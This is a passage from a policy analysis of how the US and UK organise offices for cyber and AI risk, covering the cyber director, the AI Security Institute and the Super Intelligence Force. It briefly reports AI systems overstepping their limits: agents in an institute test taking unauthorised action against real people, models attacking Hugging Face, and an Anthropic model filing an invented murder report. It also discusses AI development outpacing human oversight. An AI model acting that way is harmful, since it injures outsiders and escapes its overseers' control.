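The cyber post began in a similar way. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) traces the White House cybersecurity coordinator to George W. Bush. Obama kept the arrangement, and the first Trump administration abolished the post in 2018, in the same month as the pandemic merger. The NSC said the change removed a layer of management, since it already had senior directors for cybersecurity. Supporters of the post thought the government needed someone to settle disputes among the other managers.

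The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to advise on cyber strategy, argued in 2020 that Congress should establish a replacement by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, also urged Congress that year to consider designating a leader in the White House. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in January 2021.

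The national cyber director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy and needs Senate approval, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*. The pandemic director doesn't need Senate approval. Senate hearings let legislators question a candidate's qualifications in public, but the confirmation process can leave the job without a confirmed holder for months. Trump nominated Sean Cairncross in February 2025, and the Senate did not confirm him until August, in a vote that ExecutiveGov reports as 59 to 35.

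The law that created the office allowed up to 75 staff but provided no money, according to *United States National Cyber Director*, an encyclopedia article. By August 2021 the White House had found $250,000 to hire a few people, and an infrastructure law later that year supplied $21 million. OpenTheBooks, which tracks public spending, lists outlays of $3 million in 2022 and $19 million in 2023. By mid-2026 the president's budget provided for 85 full-time employees, though it would cut the office's funding by $3 million.

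### A budget reviewer who cannot change budgets

The director has more formal powers than a typical White House adviser. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) lists the office's duties, which include coordinating the national cyber strategy, assessing how well departments carry it out, and reporting to Congress every year. The director also reviews departments' budget proposals each year and advises their heads whether the proposals fit the strategy.

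The director could read that a department plans to spend nothing on replacing vulnerable computers and tell its head that this conflicts with the strategy, but the head could carry on anyway. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* concludes that the director has no independent authority except to hire staff. The director can write plans for responding to attacks, but needs the president to approve them and cannot force a department to act.

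A budget review can still be useful because a department may not want to explain to the White House or Congress why it ignored written advice, particularly if hackers later get in through the old computers. But this works only if someone more powerful takes up the director's complaint. Frazier quotes an early analysis by John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who wrote that the job's effectiveness "hinges on their proximity to—and the confidence of—the president they serve".

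Even a president who supports the national cyber director can complicate the job. Biden added a deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology to the NSC, so two senior officials could each claim to speak for the White House on cyber policy. The law established the director's position, while the deputy adviser belonged to the staff that runs day-to-day security decisions.

### The cyber office in 2026

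By May, AI models that could find and exploit software flaws were finding them in large numbers. The Office of Rep. Latta (2026) wrote to Cairncross that month, asking him to bring government and industry together to handle the flaws. Congress had created Cairncross's office for this sort of problem, which crosses departments and industries.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, seems to have driven much of the administration's response. Frazier cites reports that Bessent worried Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure. Officials drafted an executive order on AI and cyber security, but Trump withdrew it hours before the planned signing, without Bessent or Cairncross knowing in advance. He reportedly acted at the urging of David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who warned that the order could slow American companies.

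Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy and more authority over spending. His model is the US trade representative, a post Congress created in 1962 because it thought the State Department let foreign policy steer trade talks. By the end of the 1970s, the representative had primary responsibility for trade policy. Similar wording might discourage another department from taking over a cyber issue. It would not have saved the draft order, because Trump did not consult Cairncross or even Bessent, who had a cabinet post and far more influence.

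Cairncross still had some role. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, credits him with implementing a June order meant to give the government more visibility into AI models before release. In November, a series of outages hit banks, airlines and federal agencies. Officials said there was no evidence of a coordinated attack, but Cairncross lost his job.

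Axios first described his departure as amicable, according to VietNamNet's *Giám đốc An ninh mạng Mỹ từ chức sau loạt sự cố*, but a person familiar with the change told the *Journal* that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials. Senators had raised his lack of cyber experience before they confirmed him, so this was known before the outages. His removal shows that a director can lose the job, but not that anyone held him to account for a particular failure.

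Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the next national cyber director. She was going to start as acting director, but she could not do that while the Senate considered her for the permanent job, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is therefore running the office with Davies as his adviser. Trump sent her nomination to the Senate on 30 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *President Trump Sends 10 New Nominations to Senate Amid Cyber Shakeup*.

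Clayton has plenty of access to the president. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that he already coordinates the government's approach to AI and chairs its new AI task force. The cyber office may have more influence under him than under Cairncross, but that influence comes from Clayton's other jobs and could disappear when he leaves. He also has less time for cyber security than a full-time director would, and cannot easily act as an outside critic of the intelligence agencies' cyber work.

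### The five questions for each office

| Question | NSC pandemic directorate | Pandemic office (OPPR) | Cyber coordinator | National Cyber Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named? | A senior director | One director | One coordinator | One director, subject to Senate approval |
| To whom do they report? | The national security adviser | The president, with reports to Congress every two years | Senior White House advisers | The president, with a report to Congress every year |
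| What can they stop? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; the director can object to a budget but not change it |
| Who can remove them? | The White House, which could also abolish the directorate | The president can dismiss the director, but only Congress can abolish the office | The White House, which abolished the post in 2018 | The president can dismiss the director, but only Congress can abolish the office |
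| What happens if they fail? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty, though the president can dismiss the director |

### Why presidents centralise, and which agencies last

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis found that 62 per cent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed, contrary to the common belief that government agencies never die. Political turnover was a major cause, since new leaders often want to get rid of what their opponents built.

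How an agency is created affects how much control the president has over it. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and Lewis compared 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. Those set up by presidents or their officials were less insulated from presidential control than those Congress set up by law. Insulating features include a location outside the president's own office, fixed terms, and a board with members from both parties. Lewis later found that insulated agencies tended to last longer. This may be partly because Congress insulates the agencies it cares about most, which it would have defended anyway.

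The pandemic and cyber offices do not fit neatly into either group. Congress created them but put them in the president's own office, under directors whom the president can dismiss. They therefore have the legal protection of a statutory agency but little of its insulation. A study that counted only whether agencies existed would also miss OPPR's year without staff, because the office still existed in law.

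Andrew Rudalevige's *Managing the President's Program* (2002) helps explain why presidents want such offices. He sampled roughly 400 proposals that presidents sent to Congress between 1949 and 1996, and used archives to work out how much of each one White House staff, rather than departments, had written. Presidents relied more on White House staff when a subject was new or crossed departmental lines, which describes both pandemics and cyber attacks well. They relied more on departments when they needed technical expertise.

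Rudalevige found that proposals centralised in the White House did worse in Congress. Departments know the subject and have allies on the committees that must approve a bill, so a White House that leaves them out may lose that expertise and support. Presidents may also keep their most controversial ideas in the White House, which would make centralisation look more harmful than it is. Responding to an outbreak differs from passing a bill, but a cyber or pandemic director also needs departments' knowledge and goodwill, especially because the director cannot give them orders.

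### What the laws protected

In 2018 the White House was able to end the cyber coordinator's post and merge the pandemic directorate without asking Congress. It has not been able to abolish either of the offices that Congress created. When the administration wanted a pandemic director again in July 2026, the post still existed in law, with defined duties and a seat on the NSC. The law also let Congress demand reports and, for the cyber office, question a nominee.

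None of this makes a president hire staff or listen to them. Trump inherited both offices in 2025, and the cyber office kept its staff while the pandemic office lost all of its staff. Senate confirmation may explain some of the difference, because senators have a stake in a post they help fill. The simplest explanation is that Trump had a use for the cyber office and thought the pandemic office was a waste of money.

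Congress could write a stricter law, for example by setting a minimum number of staff or requiring departments to respond in writing to the director's advice. It could also move an office out of the White House and give its head a fixed term. That would better protect the office's work from a hostile president, but the head would probably lose easy access to the president, which was the main reason for putting the office in the White House.

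## Britain's AI taskforce and AI Security Institute

The British government has moved its AI safety experts closer to the prime minister, then away, then back, and has never needed an act of Parliament to do it. They started in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair reported to Rishi Sunak, then became an institute inside the science department. In July 2026 Andy Burnham moved the institute into a new office at the centre of government. Four months later, within days of a cyber attack on the department that pays pensions and benefits, the institute wrote to Burnham that AI might advance beyond human control. The timing allows a rough test of whether being close to a leader gets a warning heard.

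### The vaccine model

In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. Ministers took the idea from the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

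The Vaccine Taskforce belonged to the business department, but its chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reported to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. A panel of ministers jointly approved its deals, so it did not have to negotiate with each department in turn. In December 2020 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, found that the government had signed contracts with five suppliers for up to 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The government planned to spend as much as £11.7 billion on vaccines overall and had paid some of the money before anyone knew which vaccines would work. In 2022 the auditors found that the vaccination programme in England had wasted about 4 per cent of its doses, far less than planners had expected.

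Access to the prime minister surely helped the Vaccine Taskforce, but its job was also unusually clear. It had to buy vaccines that worked, and anyone could count the doses. An AI taskforce could spend money just as fast without anyone knowing whether it had succeeded, because the disasters it prevented can't be counted. The government folded the Vaccine Taskforce into other bodies in 2022.

The AI taskforce moved quickly. It became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, when it was already testing models before their release.

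The institute also gave early warnings. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as it was then called, wrote that AI systems approaching expert ability at writing software could increase cyber threats. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper, stated that people's ability to build powerful systems already outpaced their ability to make them safe. Burnham told Parliament much the same thing three years later.

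### Inside the science department

Until July 2026, the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in early 2023. It was accountable to the secretary of state through the department's usual chain. Peter Kyle, who held that job in 2025, promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about the institute's work. An ordinary department has an advantage over a prime minister's unit because Parliament can question the department's minister often, while a prime minister has little time to answer for any single body.

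The institute shows that a body can be well funded without reporting to the prime minister. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its government funding at £240 million in 2025 and its annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million a year for the equivalent American agency.

The institute lacked legal power. According to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, Kyle said in February 2025 that the voluntary agreements under which companies let the institute test their models would become mandatory. The agreements were still voluntary in October 2026.

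Kyle also renamed the body the AI Security Institute that month, to stress weapons, hacking and crime. In DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he presented the change as a way to help the economy grow, since people who trust AI will use more of it. On the same day, the department announced an agreement on economic opportunities with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

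### Two advisers, each with two superiors

Keir Starmer, who became prime minister in 2024, kept the institute in its department and appointed advisers who linked the department to his office. The first was Matt Clifford, an investor. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), the post was unpaid, reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary, and dealt almost entirely with growth. Capacity Media's *Starmer’s AI adviser exits after 6 months* reports that Clifford left after six months for family reasons.

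His successor was Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, whom Starmer appointed in August 2025. Under the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she had the same two superiors as her predecessor and split her time between 10 Downing Street and the institute. She could therefore take an alarming test result to the prime minister without going through the department.

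Having two reporting lines can be a weakness, as critics said of Britain's head of resilience in 2023. Leung's were better because one of them went to the prime minister. But that link depended on one person giving it half her time, and the notice did not specify whose instructions she should follow if the prime minister and the science secretary disagreed.

The arrangement also took Leung away from the institute for part of the week while it was losing its founding director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the department had promoted Oliver Ilott to oversee AI policy, and that Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him.

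It is hard to tell how much of Leung's advice reached the public through Starmer. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), a government letter to businesses in April 2026, warned that AI models were learning to find software weaknesses, a job that had required rare expertise. Liz Kendall, the science secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, signed it rather than Starmer. Prime ministers delegate most such letters, so this shows only that a serious AI warning still looked like departmental business.

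### Burnham abolishes the department

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished the science department almost at once. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes the reorganisation. A new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office, and contains a new AI Taskforce supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute also moved to the centre of government. Science went to an enlarged business department, while online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department.

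Kanishka Narayan, until then a junior minister, became the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. He is not a full member and splits his job between the Cabinet Office and the business department.

On 24 July the government announced that Lord Vallance would chair the taskforce. Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and helped create the Vaccine Taskforce. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* cites the Vaccine Taskforce as proof of what an empowered unit with clear accountability to the prime minister can do. In *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026), Narayan promises to bring the same urgency to AI.

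The AI Taskforce is only loosely comparable to the Vaccine Taskforce, which had one product to buy. The AI Taskforce is supposed to run the government's whole AI strategy, transform public services and spread prosperity across the country. The announcement of its remit does not mention preventing a catastrophe.

Other parts of AI policy were spread across departments. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes an AI incubator in the culture department, frontier technologies and AI preparedness in the business department, and the institute at the centre of government. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* places AI regulation in the business department too. If the institute discovers a danger, the officials who would draft a law about it therefore work elsewhere. Narayan's two posts might help connect them, though Ball found it unclear how much of this work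 Narayan would oversee day to day.

### How direct is the line?

The announcements describe three different routes to the prime minister:

- **The taskforce's chair:** Vallance reports directly to Burnham.
- **The taskforce's staff:** they report to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to Narayan. Both then report to Burnham.
- **The institute:** it belongs to the new office, but the announcements do not specify which official or minister its director reports to.

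Strictly speaking, only Vallance has a direct line to Burnham, but the people most likely to have bad news for him to pass on do not work for him. If the chair hears about a dangerous model only when the cabinet secretary's staff choose to brief him, he is in much the same position as a part-time company director.

It is also unclear who runs the taskforce. The UK government announced that Narayan would lead it, but a few weeks later Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would. Presumably Narayan sets the political direction, Ilott manages the staff, and Vallance gives advice and applies pressure. But if the taskforce overlooked a serious danger, Narayan, Ilott, Vallance and Romeo could each plausibly say that another was responsible.

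Even so, the new reporting chain is shorter than the old one. Under Starmer, a warning from the institute that did not go through Leung had to pass the department's senior officials and the science secretary before it reached Downing Street. Romeo, as cabinet secretary, works alongside the prime minister, so reporting through her may be nearly as good as reporting directly to Burnham while he is interested. It's probably worse when he isn't, because a busy cabinet secretary decides what is worth the prime minister's time.

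### What closeness could not supply

In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute's testers, a problem that reorganising the British government could not fix. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter in Parliament. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model the week before its release, although one set of those tests was unfinished.

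According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to the model Mythos 5.1, as Anthropic had made clear. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and credited conversations with the American government for this.

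Here the move to the centre may have helped, because a minister who attends Cabinet carries more weight in Washington than a junior one. But Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any access is. A law would not fully solve this either, since Parliament can't compel the White House, but a law could at least make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain.

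Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. She also asked what companies had to report after such incidents and whether those requirements were adequate.

### The last weekend of November

On the evening of Thursday 26 November, after detecting an attack, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took down its online services, including the portals for the state pension and universal credit, the main working-age benefit. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that some services stayed offline for more than 48 hours and that the department brought in 600 extra staff to answer phones. Payments continued, and officials had no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data.

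On Saturday Burnham phoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He also received the institute's letter that weekend. On Monday he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and the institute published it that afternoon at his request.

The institute's main conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it described itself as highly uncertain. It was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its judgement that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The institute also found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

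Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in August Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It also reports that the average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

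The institute's argument holds even if automation is only partial. If AI systems wrote more code and ran more experiments than a company's staff could check, the company would have to give some of the checking to other AI systems, and any mistake they missed could end up in the next generation of models. Outsiders would learn about it late, because companies now use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, summarising a Politico report, adds that clear signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

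The letter gives reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures also come from the developers, so a government that relies on companies for access to their models gets much of its evidence from them as well.

Burnham responded to the attack by ordering an investigation, an expert review of its lessons, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He promised to seek an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair.

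Unlike a taskforce, a Cabinet committee can make decisions that bind ministers as if the full Cabinet had made them, so it can settle a dispute between the business department and the Cabinet Office over who should deal with a dangerous model. The announcement named no other members and did not list what the committee would decide. The institute has no announced right to attend meetings or add items to the agenda.

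### Did access or the attack get Burnham's attention?

Several commentators cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it was the attack. The *Financial Times* thought AI had seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office, and Tom Ough of UnHerd wrote that it took both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised". Burnham gave them some support when he admitted to the committee that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister who attended Cabinet, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports.

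The warning was not new, which supports the same conclusion. The institute's founding paper had made much the same point in 2023, and AISI had published a report in May 2026 on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. Neither led a prime minister to set up a Cabinet committee.

But Burnham had been paying some attention to AI before the attack. In September he promised the United Nations General Assembly to put AI at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency, according to a joint statement in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. In October his government announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. Two earlier pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. The November Budget included £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber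 defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Budgets take weeks to prepare, so the attack is very unlikely to explain the money.

Burnham's choice of subject on 30 November is better evidence for access. After an attack on a benefits office, a prime minister would normally talk about cyber security. Burnham did, but he spent much of his time on AI systems that build other AI systems, which had nothing to do with the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has not identified the AI tools involved and that its view is an assessment, not a forensic finding. According to the National Cyber Security Centre, hackers in the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply. Burnham is unlikely to have moved from that to recursive self-improvement unless somebody had explained it to him. He credited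 Narayan with raising the whole government's understanding within a few months.

My reading of the sequence would be too neat if it left out everything else in the news.

 

OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems, and researchers at Anthropic had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Canada's prime minister signed an international call for control of frontier models in September, although no Canadian ministry had been attacked. Burnham might have reached the same position a little later from news coverage alone. Most likely, the attack determined when he spoke and how urgently, and the people around him shaped what he said. A quiet month would test the new arrangement much harder, because the institute would have to persuade him without a recent attack to support its case.

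### Growth and safety under one roof

Critics of the reorganisation worry that the office that promotes AI now also houses the people who test it for dangers. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model while ministers were asking its developer to build a data centre in Wales, the same minister would receive the warning and want the investment. Vallance also chairs the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, which gives him another reason to stay on good terms with technology companies.

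The government replies that growth and safety support each other, because the public will not adopt AI that it does not trust. Burnham relies on the same idea when he describes the new committee as meant to unlock AI's opportunities while managing it safely. The idea is true over the long run, but it doesn't help much when a safety warning conflicts with a planned launch. The objection to combining the two aims is weaker than it looks as a criticism of Burnham, since the science department had already combined them. Somebody has to weigh growth against safety, and a prime minister has more authority to do it than anyone else. The institute could protect the case for safety by publishing its findings before ministers have weighed them.

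### Can the institute contradict the prime minister?

An adviser inside a leader's office may hesitate to embarrass that leader. The November letter doesn't show whether the institute would hesitate, because Burnham wanted it published and it supported what he planned to say. A better test would be a letter in which the institute concluded that his own AI strategy was dangerous, but he might not ask for it to be published.

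Some signs are encouraging. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned after the reorganisation that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. He was openly criticising the new prime minister's first big decision. AISI also disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own between late July and late September. During one of its cyber tests, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It published a further investigation in October. This compares well with OpenAI, which took until September to tell Australia about a June break-in.

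Advisers can also lose their independence by moving to the companies they used to advise on. Clifford later took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked Narayan what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it. Clifford had advised on growth, but it would be a bigger problem if a safety adviser had a future employer in mind.

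### The five questions for each body

| Question | AI Taskforce | AI Security Institute | AI Cabinet Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named? | Vallance as chair, with Narayan and Ilott both described as leading it | Hogarth as chair, and a director | The prime minister |
| To whom do they report? | The chair to the prime minister; the staff to the cabinet secretary and the AI minister | The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Parliament, through the prime minister |
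| What can they stop? | Nothing stated | Nothing; it tests models with the developers' agreement | Other ministers' plans, but not a company's model without a legal power |
| Who can remove them? | The prime minister, who could also abolish the taskforce | The government, which could also move or close the institute | The prime minister can dissolve the committee; only his party, Parliament or voters can remove him |
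| What happens if they fail? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | Questions in Parliament, and perhaps the loss of office |

The committee gives the clearest answer to the first question, because a prime minister who has taken personal charge of AI risk cannot easily blame a department. But he also answers for everything else the government does, so voters are unlikely to remove him over an AI failure unless it is very large.

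### One leader's interest

Three prime ministers in three years have each put AI safety in a different place in government. Sunak set up a taskforce that reported directly to him, Starmer relied on a department and a part-time adviser, and Burnham moved it next door. None of them needed Parliament's permission, and Burnham's successor won't either. The White House pandemic office still existed in law after its staff had gone, but no equivalent statute would preserve the institute, even in name, if a future prime minister lost interest in it.

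Raconteur reports that the Institute for Government estimates setting up a new department costs at least £15 million, and that lost productivity costs far more. Clifford called the abolition of the science department a big mistake that would waste valuable time. A consultant who works with the government told Ball in July that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October.

Downing Street argues that a separate department kept technology apart from the rest of the economy, and that spreading it across government puts it where it can have most effect. That is a reasonable case for moving research funding closer to industry, but a weaker one for moving a testing institute whose staff need specialised equipment, steady relationships with developers and time to think. The government's better defence is that in November a warning from those staff reached the prime minister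 over a weekend and MPs heard it on the Monday.

Burnham could make the arrangement last longer by giving the institute a legal basis. Ministers have refused to do this for the preparedness body that the Covid-19 Inquiry wanted. An act could keep the institute in the prime minister's office while guaranteeing its right to publish, to report to Parliament and to test models before release. The right to test would fulfil a promise Kyle made in February 2025. For now, the government is heading towards more voluntary rules. The institute plans to publish draft industry standards within weeks, covering how companies monitor their models, disclose automated research and manage the risks.

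## The United States Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after six technology executives signed the White House accord on AI safety. Its four leaders also run other parts of the government, and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The force is about as close to the president as Britain's AI Taskforce is to the prime minister, but it is temporary, with 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do.

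### A charter known from press reports

The White House has not published the force's charter, but Politico and the *Wall Street Journal* obtained copies. According to Politico's account, carried in Croatian by N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, the force has three main tasks:

1. Find ways to make the government and companies readier for threats from AI. This covers finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, with special attention to biosecurity and the water supply.
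2. Review how AI companies tell the government about security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and recommend improvements to the government's response.
3. Write a report on AI risks, including threats to civil liberties, cyber security, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation.

In his announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump also gave the force the broader aim of coordinating the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI.

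Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Other members include the vice president, JD Vance, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, are outside advisers.

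Press accounts of the charter mention no staff or budget, so the leaders presumably borrow people from their own agencies. The report's deadline is slightly unclear. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the 120 days began when the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the report due on 12 February 2027. If the count began with Trump's announcement, it would be due on 1 February. Wiles can extend the force's work or hand it to another agency.

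### What it can order and what it can recommend

The force reviews, coordinates and recommends. None of the reported terms would let it demand documents from a company, stop a launch or overrule a department. Officials told the *Journal* that they would leave industry to manage most of the risk, and the charter makes the AI companies ultimately responsible for it. This arrangement doesn't create anyone who can punish a company for managing the risk badly.

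The force may recommend stronger measures. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force will examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches and jailbreaks. Congress would probably have to pass such a law.

In October the four leaders warned AI companies that late notification, inadequate fixes and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Accounts differ on what prompted the warning. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* dates it to 10 October, days after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police. The company had taken more than two months to tell the police. Stan dates the warning to the following week and reports that the force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications.

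The force had no reporting system at the time of the warning and agreed to develop one only at its first meeting, so TRT Haber goes too far in treating the warning as the start of compulsory accountability. Clayton said on television that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Both can take companies to court, but they need evidence that a company has broken an existing law.

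Ferguson's place among the leaders still matters. Trump had left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but Ferguson, its chair, now runs the force's committee on law enforcement.

### The earlier post held by David Sacks

The force took over a role that one person had held part-time. At the start of his second term, Trump made Sacks, a venture capitalist, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of government work a year and let him keep an outside career. Although no law created his post, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan as key architects of the administration's AI agenda.

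Critics objected that Sacks could profit from his own advice. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency while he kept some holdings. His spokesperson replied that he had followed the rules, that ethics officials had decided which investments he should sell, and that the job had cost him money.

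The number of investments is a poor measure of how much he stood to gain, since many may have been small. But he mainly answered the charge that he broke the rules, and did not explain why the government's main adviser on an industry should have any investments in it.

Sacks gave up the adviser's post in March 2026 and concentrated on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. MeriTalk reports that Trump had named Sacks and Michael Kratsios co-chairs when he set up the council. Sacks still had influence after leaving the post, since Trump reportedly dropped the May draft order on AI and cyber security at his urging.

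Sacks will also lead the force's risk study, which the force has asked the science council to write. The study will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and what the White House calls "model control and accountability". If he still owns stakes in AI companies, the old conflict of interest now affects the main evidence the force will use. On conflicts of interest, the force is only a partial improvement on the post it replaced. Its four leaders are full-time officials under stricter ethics rules, but they have given the study to someone who was not a full-time official under those rules.

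### Who else works on AI risk

The force has to coordinate several bodies that already deal with AI:

| Body | Work on AI risk in 2026 | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Tests models and works on standards | None; companies take part voluntarily |
| Commerce secretary | Controls exports of sensitive technology | Can restrict who may use a model |
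| National Security Agency (NSA), with the Treasury and the federal cyber security agency | Secret tests of models' hacking ability | None under the June 2026 order |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Helps companies share information on software flaws | None |
| White House science office and the science council | Advise the president; the council is writing the risk study | None |
| FTC and Justice Department | Investigate companies and take them to court | Can enforce existing law |

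The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, got its role from an order that Trump signed on 2 June in place of the draft he had dropped in May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the order a scaled-back version of the draft, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two nearly identical. Both describe oversight under the order as voluntary.

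The order gave the NSA, the Treasury and the cyber security agency until 1 August to develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack. According to Axios, the three also had to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. In July Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, announced a separate group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share the software flaws they found. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that one purpose was to avoid duplicated effort.

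Within days of the June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took down its Fable and Mythos models. NSA analysts, who had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in classified networks, also lost access, according to *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, an opinion piece in The Bulwark. Meanwhile, Bessent and Cairncross were still at odds, and Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI.

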